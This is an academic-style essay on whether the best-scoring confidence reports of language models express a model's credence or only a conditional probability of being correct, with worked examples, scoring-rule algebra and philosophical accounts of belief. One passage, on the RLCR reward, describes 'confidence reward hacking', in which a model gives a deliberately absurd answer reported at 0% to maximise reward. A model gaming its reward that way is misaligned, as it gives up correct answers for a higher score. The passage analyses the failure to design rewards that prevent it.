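# Do the best-scoring confidence reports express a model's credence or only the information it uses?

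## Confidence reports, scoring rules and credence

A confidence report is the number or phrase a language model gives for the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers ask for these reports because models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is right. Suppose a user asks a model who directed the film *Fight Club*. The model outputs "David Fincher" and, when the user asks how likely that is to be right, "70%". A grader checks the answer against the record and computes a score from the reported probability and whether the answer was correct. During training, an algorithm uses such scores to adjust the model's parameters so that reports that score well become more common.

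The 70% must describe the subjective uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or limited computation, since Fincher either directed the film or did not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give reports of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and they note that once the model has given an answer, its objective probability of being correct is either 0 or 1. The 70% might be the model's credence, its degree of belief that Fincher directed the film, or it might be an estimate that answers like this one, to questions like this one, are right about 70% of the time. A teacher who knows a pupil's record can put 70% on the pupil's next history answer without having any opinion about the history. A pupil who says 70% about the same answer is normally expressing such an opinion, but gets the same score as the teacher.

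### Scores and calibration

A scoring rule takes a probability report q and an outcome a and returns a number. Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between q and a, (q − a)². A report of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is correct and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report assigned to the outcome, so the same report scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if the answer is correct and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it is wrong. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

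The two rules differ most when a confident report turns out wrong. Damani and colleagues print the outputs of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B for the question of who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud, and all three versions got it wrong. The base model's answer was Lisa Levin, with a confidence of 0.95, for a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0 (lower is better on both). The answer from a version trained with rewards only for correct answers was Laurence C. Smith, with a confidence of 100%, for a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. The answer from the version whose reward also included a Brier penalty was a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", with a confidence of 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.06 and a logarithmic score of 0.29.

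Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is best only when the report equals the probability used to take the expectation. The definition leaves open whose probability that is. A human forecaster who picks a report to get the best expected score uses her own credences. A training algorithm averages scores over answers that were actually right or wrong, so training on either rule pushes reports towards the probability of being correct given whatever information the report depends on.

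A model's confidence reports are calibrated when 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other number it reports. In symbols, P(correct given report = p) = p. Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, so a single report of 70% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by reported confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on fifty questions and gets 40 right, then reports 60% on another fifty and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

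ECE does not measure whether the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. The model in the example gets 70 of 100 right, so if it reported 70% every time, its ECE would be zero, but the reports would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

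AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. In the example above, AUROC is 0.62, counting ties as half a win. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it stays the same if a model inflates all of them by the same amount. If the model in the example raised its reports to 100% and 70%, its AUROC would stay at 0.62, but its ECE would triple to 0.15.

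ECE and AUROC can rank real models in opposite orders. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the version that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers was right about 91% of the time and always reported confidence between 85% and 100%. Its ECE was good, at 0.09, but its AUROC was only 0.50. The version they trained with the Brier penalty had a much worse ECE, 0.30, but a better AUROC, 0.73. Damani and colleagues treat the first model's good calibration as an accident, because its confidence was uniformly high and the test happened to be easy.

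### Two readings of credence

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what a credence is, even in people. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish mentalists, who hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either, from behaviourists, who hold that they are constructs that re-describe what people do. Their example is a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office does not. A mentalist takes that belief to be an inner state that helped cause him to leave, while a behaviourist takes talk of the belief to be a compact way of describing a pattern in his choices. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically take the mentalist view and economists the behaviourist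 one.

The behaviourist reading can still yield exact numbers. Suppose an agent will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and its other choices fit the same pattern, its credence is 0.7. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved the general result that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. On this reading, no further fact hidden in the agent makes the number right or wrong.

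Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean them in the mentalist sense, as states inside the model. These researchers cite what models report and how often a model repeats an answer over many trials, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent choices. The researchers also expect credences to give insight into how a model processes a question, which a construct that causes nothing could not do. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. The behaviourist reading still has a practical advantage, because anyone can check whether a model's choices fit its reports without first finding a belief inside it.

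### Evidence other than the report

To compare a model's report with its credence, researchers need a way to measure the credence without relying on the report. Most start from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small predictor trained to estimate some quantity from those activations, such as whether the answer is correct, without changing the model. The simplest probe that Sarfati and colleagues use averages the activations over all the words of the text and takes a weighted sum of the averages.

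A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or that the information has the form of a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which statements are true even if the activations encoded only desires, as long as the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the statements' truth. Steering comes closer to a causal test, because the researcher adds a vector to the activations in the middle of the computation and observes how the output changes.

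Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its own answer, and measuring it requires no access to the activations. Damani and colleagues average it over the answer's length. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) object to treating it as a credence because it measures uncertainty about wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability however sure the model is of the claim. Answer probability is distorted in the opposite direction when models reason before they answer. Such a model has usually settled on its answer by the time it writes it, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1.

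Damani and colleagues measured the effect on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Answer probability ranked the answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of the reports from the model they trained with the Brier penalty. But its values were far too high, and its ECE was 0.36, against 0.03 for those reports. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which compares the two signals on identical answers, notes that calculating ECE means treating a score as a probability of being correct, which a token probability need not be.

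### What it would be for a report to track a credence

Researchers often say that a confidence report tracks or reflects what a model believes, and they can mean at least three things by this. The report may equal the model's credence. It may rise and fall with the credence. Or it may depend causally on the credence, so that changing the credence would change the report.

An invented example shows how covariation differs from equality. Suppose a model has the following credences in its answers to three kinds of question and is underconfident about all three.

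| Kind of question | Credence | Share of answers correct | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Capital cities | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Simple sums | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The reports rise with the credences but never equal them. They are also perfectly calibrated, and they score better than the credences would under a proper scoring rule. On film directors, a report of 80% gets an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting the credence of 60% would get 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. So where a model's credences are badly calibrated, training on the score moves its reports away from them. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how far to rely on the answers. Keeling and Street call obtaining such reports eliciting a probability, as opposed to measuring a credence, and it is enough for many engineering purposes.

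How much it matters that the reports differ from the credences depends on what the numbers in a credence mean, which Elliott (2024) discusses in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*. If the numbers represent only the order of an agent's confidence in different propositions, then any rescaling that keeps the order represents the same beliefs, and the column of reports describes this model's beliefs as well as the column of credences does. But Elliott observes that many standard theories of rational belief and decision assume more than an ordering. On those theories, credences of 60% and 80% are different states, so the report misstates the model's credence.

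The table does not show whether the report causally depends on the credence. The network might compute its report from its credence, by halving the distance to certainty, or from the topic alone, having learned in training that its answers about film directors are right four times in five. Both mechanisms produce the same three rows. An experiment could distinguish them by changing the credence while holding the topic fixed and checking whether the report changed. This test presupposes a credence that can cause something, as mentalists believe. A behaviourist can instead ask whether whatever drives the model's choices also drives its reports.

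Lin, Hilton and Evans call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. They note that calibration does not guarantee honesty, because a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated individual, without sharing that individual's beliefs. But the reports concern the model's own answers, and models and people have different strengths. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to state its confidence, beat most people on a computer-security quiz but was much worse than they were at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. Copying the confidence of human writers would therefore have left it poorly calibrated.

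To get the best score, a model should imitate a teacher who knows how often this pupil is right on each kind of question. Training with a proper scoring rule provides the long record of marked answers that such a teacher would need. Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions was misrepresenting its confidence. This is less clear for a model trained to the best possible score, because its reported 70% might be its own degree of belief or only a teacher's estimate of how often it is right on such questions.

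## The best-scoring report is a conditional probability

A teacher who gives a pupil a 70% chance of answering the next question correctly may know the subject, the pupil's past marks or how long the pupil hesitated. The best number for her to report depends on which of these she uses. The same is true of a language model's confidence reports. For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra give the best report for any choice of information.

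### Deriving the optimal report

Let Y be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let Z be the conditioning information, meaning the features the report depends on, such as the question's topic. Let r(Z) be the report and e(Z) be P(Y = 1 given Z), the share of answers with that value of Z that are correct.

Consider all the answers that have one value of Z in common. They get the same report r, and a fraction e of them is correct, so their average Brier loss is e(1 − r)² + (1 − e)r². Multiplying out gives r² − 2er + e, which equals (r − e)² + e(1 − e). Averaging over the values of Z gives the expected loss:

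E[(r(Z) − Y)²] = E[(r(Z) − e(Z))²] + E[e(Z)(1 − e(Z))]

Only the squared gap between r(Z) and e(Z) depends on the report. It is zero if the report always equals e(Z) and positive otherwise, so e(Z) is the optimal report, and training the report can at most close this gap. The rest of the loss is the same whatever the model reports. For a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It falls only when Z gains features, which can split such a group into answers that are nearly always right and answers that are nearly always wrong.

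The derivation uses only how often answers are correct and which features the report depends on, so a credence enters the derivation only if it is one of those features.

The result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that under any such rule, the conditional distribution of the outcome given Z has a better expected score than any other forecast based on Z. The paper also compares two forecasters, one of whom knows everything the other knows and something more. If each reports the probability conditional on what they know, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as good. It is strictly better unless the extra information is independent of the outcome given what both of them know.

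*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) splits the expected score of any forecast into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, where lower scores are better. Uncertainty is the expected loss from always reporting the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much the true share of correct answers varies from one reported value to another. Reliability is the average gap between reports and true shares, measured as a squared difference for the Brier score. Despite the name, a higher reliability term is worse, and a calibrated forecast has a reliability term of zero.

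Bröcker also shows that every conditional probability is calibrated. So the optimal report is calibrated whatever Z contains, and a richer Z improves the score only by raising resolution.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions on familiar and obscure topics, and its activations contain a signal of how strongly it recalls the answer. The questions fall in equal numbers into four groups, with these shares of correct answers:

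| | Strong recall | Weak recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 95% | 45% |
| Obscure topic | 75% | 5% |

The model is right 55% of the time overall, so if its report uses no features, the best-scoring report is 55% for every answer. If the report uses only the topic, the best-scoring values are the row averages, 70% for familiar topics and 40% for obscure ones. If it uses only recall, they are the column averages, 85% for strong recall and 25% for weak. If it uses both features, they are the four shares themselves.

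Now suppose the model also has a credence in each answer that depends only on recall. This credence is 95% when recall is strong and 50% when recall is weak, so the model is overconfident in both cases. The table compares the optimal reports with a report that states this credence unchanged. Each Brier loss is the uncertainty, 0.2475, plus the miscalibration (Bröcker's reliability term) minus the resolution.

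| Report based on | Values | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Topic | 70%, 40% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.225 |
| Recall | 85%, 25% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1575 |
| Topic and recall | 95%, 45%, 75%, 5% | 0 | 0.115 | 0.1325 |
| The credence as it stands | 95%, 50% | 0.03625 | 0.09 | 0.19375 |

All four optimal reports are calibrated, but the best has just over half the loss of the worst. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order, with losses of 0.69, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.41.

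Holzmann and Eulert's result on nested information explains most of this ordering, but not why recall beats topic, since neither feature includes the other. A forecaster who knew only the recall signal could imitate the topic-based report by adding noise. When recall was strong, she would say 70% three times in four and 40% otherwise. When it was weak, she would say 70% one time in four and 40% otherwise. The share correct would be 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.70 among the answers she gave 70%, and 0.40 among those she gave 40%. Her record would match the topic-based report's, so without the noise she must do at least as well as that report under any proper scoring rule. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) gives a general condition under which the more spread out of two calibrated forecasts dominates the other.

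Stating the credence gives a Brier score of 0.19375, compared with 0.1575 for the optimal report based on recall (lower is better). Both reports depend on the same feature and rank the answers identically, so they have the same AUROC, about 0.80. Training on the Brier score would lower a report that started at the credence from 95% to 85% and from 50% to 25%. The credence still scores better than the calibrated report based on topic, because recall separates right answers from wrong ones much better than topic does.

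The optimal report based on recall rises with the credence but never equals it. It is 85% when the credence is 95%, and 25% when the credence is 50%. The optimal report based on topic is statistically independent of the credence, because strong recall is as common on obscure topics as on familiar ones. Someone who sees a model report 70% based on topic learns nothing about its credence, although 70% of such answers are correct.

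The report based on both features depends on more than the credence. When the credence is 95%, the report is 95% on familiar topics and 75% on obscure ones. In this example, one could still infer the credence from the report, since reports of 95% and 75% both go with strong recall.

### When the optimal report equals the credence

Suppose the credence is one of the features in Z. The optimal report equals the credence in every case if and only if the credence is calibrated and nothing else in Z adds information about whether the answer is correct.

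Let B be the credence. If nothing else in Z adds information, the optimal report, P(correct given Z), equals P(correct given B), and if B is also calibrated, that probability is B. Conversely, suppose the optimal report always equals B. Then in every group of answers with credence B, however finely Z divides them, a fraction B is correct. So B is calibrated, and the remaining features in Z add no information about correctness.

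The credence in the example fails on both counts, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much each failure adds to the loss. For any score that a predictor computes from a larger set of features, the loss is the sum of the score's miscalibration, the information lost in reducing the features to the score, and the uncertainty that remains given all the features. If the features are topic and recall and the score is the credence, the three parts are 0.03625, 0.025 and 0.1325, which add up to 0.19375.

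Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration, which replaces each value of a score with a better one, can reduce only the miscalibration. Here it would replace 95% with 85% and 50% with 25%, bringing the loss to 0.1575. To remove the other 0.025, the report has to use the topic.

A calibrated credence can therefore differ from the best-scoring report. If the model's credence had been 85% when recall was strong and 25% when it was weak, it would have equalled the best-scoring report based on recall alone. But if the report could also use the topic, the best-scoring report would differ from the credence in all four groups, by 10 percentage points when recall was strong and by 20 when it was weak. In a network whose report can draw on all its activations, the two would match only if the credence took into account all the information about the answer's correctness that the report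 can use from those activations.

### Two expectations

Weighting outcomes by the forecaster's own probabilities can favour a different report from weighting them by how often they occur. In the worked example, the model's credence in answers with strong recall is 95%, but only 85% of them are correct:

| Report | Expected Brier loss by the model's credence | Average Brier loss in training |
|---|---|---|
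| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.1375 |
| 85% | 0.0575 | 0.1275 |

Holzmann and Eulert use both kinds of expectation. They define a proper scoring rule using the expectation under a distribution the forecaster might report, but their theorem about conditional distributions uses the expectation under the probabilities that govern the outcomes. According to Bröcker, researchers in the 1960s treated scoring rules mainly as a way to reward human experts. Weather services later built up long archives of forecasts and outcomes, which made it sensible to compare forecasts with observed frequencies instead.

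Gradient training uses the observed outcomes without weighting them by the model's credence, so it favours a report of 85% for these answers.

The model does influence the average in another way, because the objective that Damani and colleagues use averages over answers the model samples as well as over the training questions. The model's probabilities therefore affect which answers occur, but not which are right. As training makes a larger share of the answers correct, the optimal report rises.

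The optimal report also depends on the mix of questions. If obscure topics were three times as common as familiar ones, the optimal report based on recall alone would fall from 85% to 80% for strong recall and from 25% to 15% for weak recall. The optimal report based on both features would not change, because accuracy in each of the four groups would stay the same. A person who learned of the new mix might well revise her credences, but the training average shifts whether or not the model's credences do.

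### The RLCR reward

So far the answers have been fixed, and training has affected only the reports. Damani and colleagues train a model to choose both, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model reports confidence q, its reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)²

A correct answer with a report of 70% earns a reward of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong answer with the same report earns −0.49.

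Their theorem assumes that each possible answer has some probability p of being correct. Under that assumption, the expected reward for any answer is highest when q = p, and among answers reported this way, it is highest for the answer with the greatest p. Both parts follow from the decomposition above. The expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². Setting q = p makes the squared gap zero and leaves p², which grows with p. If a model can give one answer with a 60% chance of being right or another with a 30% chance, its highest expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

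The bonus for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the 60% answer would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a report of 0% would score 0, the highest possible. Adding the same bonus to the logarithmic score does not solve the problem. An answer with an even chance of being right, reported at 50%, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, still below the absurd answer's 0. Damani and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for other proper scoring rules only if they are bounded, and the logarithmic score is not.

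*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) calls this failure confidence reward hacking and shows that it can occur on practical datasets as well as in theory. The paper also works out which rewards avoid it, including rewards whose bonus for correctness varies with the reported confidence. For example, if the Brier penalty in RLCR is multiplied by a constant k, the reward avoids the failure only when k is at most 1. With k = 2, an answer that has a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, so the absurd answer again earns more.

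The same reward can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least some threshold t. The model earns 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average reward is Y − (q − Y)². A different distribution of thresholds gives a different reward, which is strictly proper as long as the distribution gives every range of thresholds some weight.

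Wu and colleagues also take confidence estimates from a critic, a network that some training algorithms use to predict how much reward the model's output will get. The critic learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions, so when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its optimal prediction is again the probability that the answer is correct given the critic's input. The critic doesn't write the answers, and its optimal prediction estimates how often the model is right, much like the teacher's estimate of her pupil. The theorem applies equally to this prediction and to a report that the model writes.

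### What recent work conditions on

The RLCR theorem treats the correctness of a given answer as random, although Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote that only a limited predictor can be uncertain about a fixed answer. If Z contains the full text of the question and the answer, e(Z) is always 0 or 1, so the optimal report is 0% or 100% and the expected loss is zero. A report of 70% can be optimal only for a predictor that cannot make full use of the text.

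Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture, turn different input texts into different activations. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts with the same activations, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations. So in principle, conditioning on the activations after the model has read an answer is as good as conditioning on the answer itself. But neither the model nor a probe can always compute from the activations whether an answer is right.

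*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this limitation precise by defining information relative to the predictors someone can use. For example, an encrypted message contains a lot of information about an opponent's plans in the standard mathematical sense, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. On this approach, a network's optimal report is the best one it can compute, which can be 70% even when the text settles whether the answer is right.

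Recent papers on confidence training choose Z differently. Suppose a model samples ten answers to one question and six are right. If the report may depend only on the question, the best report is 60% for all ten. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) define their target this way, as the probability, given the question, that the model answers correctly. Their loss averages the squared error over the possible reports from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the target, which is 67 if the target is 0.667.

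Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that the question-level probability is the right target for some purposes. Someone deciding how many attempts to pay for needs to know how often the model solves the question, and the result of one attempt is a poor guide to that. The paper calls agreement with this probability *capability calibration* and distinguishes it from *response calibration*, which concerns a single answer.

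If the report can also depend on the answer, it can differ between the six right answers and the four wrong ones, to the extent that the predictor can distinguish them. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, condition on the question and everything the model has written before the report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* conditions on the model's internal representation of the question, the reasoning and the answer and, with that conditioning, derives the same split of the Brier loss as above.

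Not every training target has the conditional probability that this answer is correct as its optimum. Fan and colleagues train the report towards the average of two numbers: whether this answer was right, and the share of eight sampled answers to the same question, including this one, that were right. Averaging makes the target less noisy, but it moves the optimum towards the model's success rate on the question. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the model gets the question right 60% of the time, the best report under this target is 77%, which is neither of those probabilities. Reporting 77% instead of 90% adds about 0.017 to the expected Brier loss for such answers.

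Other researchers train a probe on the model's activations instead of using its report. At each step of a model's reasoning, the probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the activations from that step and earlier steps to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. Each step includes all the information from the step before, so by Holzmann and Eulert's result, the optimal estimate can only improve, on average, as the reasoning proceeds.

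That result concerns optimal predictors, and with real data the gain from a richer Z can be too small to detect. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) predicted correctness on questions with fixed answer options, first from 24 features of the scores that a model gave to the options, then from those features plus all the activations from the middle and final layers. Adding the activations lowered the Brier loss in two of eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.008 and 0.011. In the other six, the difference was too uncertain to show whether the loss rose or fell. The activations may have held little further information about correctness in those cases, or the predictor may have failed to learn it from the examples it had.

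### How close training comes to the optimum

A trained network only approximates the optimal report, because it cannot compute every function of Z and training does not always find the best function it can compute. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. The credence in the worked example fails this test, since replacing 95% with 85% and 50% with 25% reduces the loss by 0.036. The report based on topic passes, although its loss is far above what a report using recall could reach. Good calibration after training is therefore weak evidence about which features a network's report depends on.

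Models that write their confidence as a number face a further obstacle, because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before any such training, each of the three models it tested reported confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its responses. It also proves that the training signal for a number is proportional to how often the model produces it, so a model that nearly always reports 95% learns very slowly to report anything else.

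When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the RLCR reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model moved its reports closer to its average accuracy without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Randomness in the reports also adds to the loss. If the optimal report is 70% and a model reports 60% or 80% with equal chance, its expected Brier loss is 0.01 higher than if it always reported 70%. Fan and colleagues avoid this by computing the report from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the relative probability of the high-confidence token as the report. This lets them train the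 report directly on the squared error.

They compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, also with Qwen3-8B. In a single training run of each, the RLCR model had a Brier loss of 0.181 and an AUROC of 0.84, while the model trained with their method had 0.088 and 0.93. Some of the difference in Brier loss comes from better answers, since their model got 75% of the problems right and the RLCR model 68%. But if the RLCR model had reported 68% every time, its loss would have been only 0.217, so its trained reports removed about a sixth of that loss.

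## The view that an optimal report expresses the model's credence

When a good weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, that number is both her degree of belief that it will rain and her best estimate of how often it rains on days like this. On the most optimistic view of confidence training, the same is true of a language model, and a report with the best possible score expresses the model's credence. Defenders can appeal to Leonard Savage's theory of elicitation, a theorem about how rational agents respond to evidence, the role that credences play in thought, and the effect of training for truthfulness on a model's internal states.

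### Eliciting a probability

*Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (Savage, 1971) explains why proper scoring rules reward honesty. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) quotes most of the paper's last section, on practical problems, and comments on it.

Suppose a respondent has credence c that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and will receive a Brier penalty for the number q she reports. The algebra for the optimal report is the same as before, with her credence replacing the share of correct answers. She expects a penalty of (q − c)² + c(1 − c), which is lowest when q = c, so her best report is her credence.

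Savage thought that the formula would hardly matter to a respondent who understood that the contract rewards her for reporting her own probabilities. She can ask herself what they are and report them. An ideal respondent would give the same answers under every proper rule, however small the payments.

The argument assumes that the person reporting wants only the best expected score. Savage warned that large payments lead experts to report numbers that partly reflect how they value money. Suppose an expert with a credence of 80% receives one dollar minus the Brier penalty. If she values money in proportion to its square root, she does best to report about 74%. A student competing for a single prize wants the best chance of the top score, which may require different reports from those that give the best average score. Savage also noted that a professional may care about looking competent as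 well as being competent.

Savage was more hopeful about practice. People who had experimented on themselves and others generally felt that frequent use of scoring rules helped a person arrive at her own probability faster and more accurately. A defender of the credence view can likewise describe confidence training as teaching a model to state a degree of belief that it already has but expresses badly. But Savage conceded that the claim about practice was hard to test and even hard to state precisely. If a person's reports improve, she may have become better at finding the opinion she already had, or she may have formed a new one.

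### Responding to evidence

Elicitation links a report to a credence, but the optimal report is the probability of being correct given the information used. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, connect that probability to credence for a rational agent. Their agent is about to receive one of several pieces of evidence and evaluates policies for what credences to adopt after each. They prove that the policy with the best expected accuracy is conditionalisation, in which an agent who receives evidence E adopts the probabilities she previously had on the supposition that E.

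The proof for a strictly proper score starts by writing a policy's expected score as a sum, with one term for each piece of evidence the agent might receive. The term for E is her probability for E times her expected score, given E, for the credences the policy assigns in response to E. Because the score is strictly proper, this term is best when those credences are her probabilities given E. She can choose credences for each piece of evidence separately, so always conditionalising is the best policy overall.

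An agent might correctly expect 85% of her answers to be right when her recall is strong and 25% when it is weak. When she notices strong recall, her credence becomes 85%, which is also the best-scoring report based on recall. For her, a report that tracks the information she uses therefore also tracks her credence.

This depends on her original credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states that conditionalisation is best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function". If she had originally expected 95% of her strong-recall answers to be right, conditionalising would have left her as overconfident as the model in the worked example. A rational agent who also saw thousands of marked answers would normally correct her expectations, and her credences would approach the best-scoring reports.

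According to Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, the theorem also holds only if the agent is certain that whatever she learns is true and that exactly one of the propositions she might learn is true. The Monty Hall puzzle shows how the second condition can fail. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors that is empty, choosing at random if both are. You might learn that door 2 is empty or that door 3 is empty, but both are true if the prize is behind door 1.

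Suppose you pick door 1 in the Monty Hall problem and the host opens door 3. If you conditionalise only on door 3 being empty, your credence that the prize is behind door 1 rises to 1/2, and your expected Brier loss is 0.25. If you conditionalise on the host having shown you that door 3 is empty, your credence stays at 1/3, and your expected loss is 0.22. Schoenfield proves more generally that the most accurate policy is to conditionalise on having learned a proposition, which can differ from conditionalising on the proposition itself.

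Her correction fits a network well. An optimal report conditions on the fact that certain features, such as activations, have certain values. These features always have exactly one set of values, so the facts a report might condition on never overlap as the host's two messages do.

### Doing the work of a credence

These results describe what a rational agent would do, and a language model might have no credences at all. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, so they would look for something in the model that plays the role of a credence. A credence combines a thinker's evidence about a proposition, comes in degrees, and affects what the thinker says, infers and does. A network whose reports are close to optimal must somehow combine signs that its answer is right or wrong into a single graded assessment, which is a large part of that role.

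For anyone who knows the question and the answer, this verdict about the model's answer is equivalent to one about Fincher, which is what the credence should be about. Suppose the teacher who puts 70% on her pupil's next answer being correct hears that he named Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*. If she keeps her 70%, coherence requires her to put 70% on Fincher having directed it. Her evidence is the pupil's record, but that can support a credence about Fincher, since people believe many things because a reliable person told them.

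The state behind a network's report could represent a 70% chance that the answer is right without influencing what the model outputs when a user asks directly whether Fincher directed the film. The state would then carry information about the film without functioning fully as a belief about it.

In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage remarks that pain in a weatherman's big toe could conceivably be more useful for planning picnics than the weatherman's opinion. The pain comes in degrees and may respond to the weather, but it isn't a belief about rain, at least until the weatherman starts to take it into account. For choosing between sources of probabilities, Savage defined an expert as a mechanism "possibly with human components" that generates numbers someone might use instead of their own. Such a mechanism can be worth consulting whether or not it believes anything. The functional argument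 therefore needs to show that the state behind a good report also shapes the model's other outputs about the proposition.

### Training for truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) also hold that carrying information is not enough for belief. Snow with tracks in it carries information about the local wildlife without knowing anything about it. They set aside the dispute over whether language models represent the world at all, and argue that a representation counts as a belief because of the standard of correctness that applies to it. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, your belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are.

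On this account, a model that has only learned to predict text generally has no beliefs, because its internal states are there to help it predict the next token. Even if it builds an accurate picture of the world, the accuracy matters only as a means to prediction, and a simpler but false picture would be better for that purpose if it predicted the text better. Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding truthful answers, so that truth becomes part of the internal states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to perception, or training it on text chosen for being true, could have the same effect.

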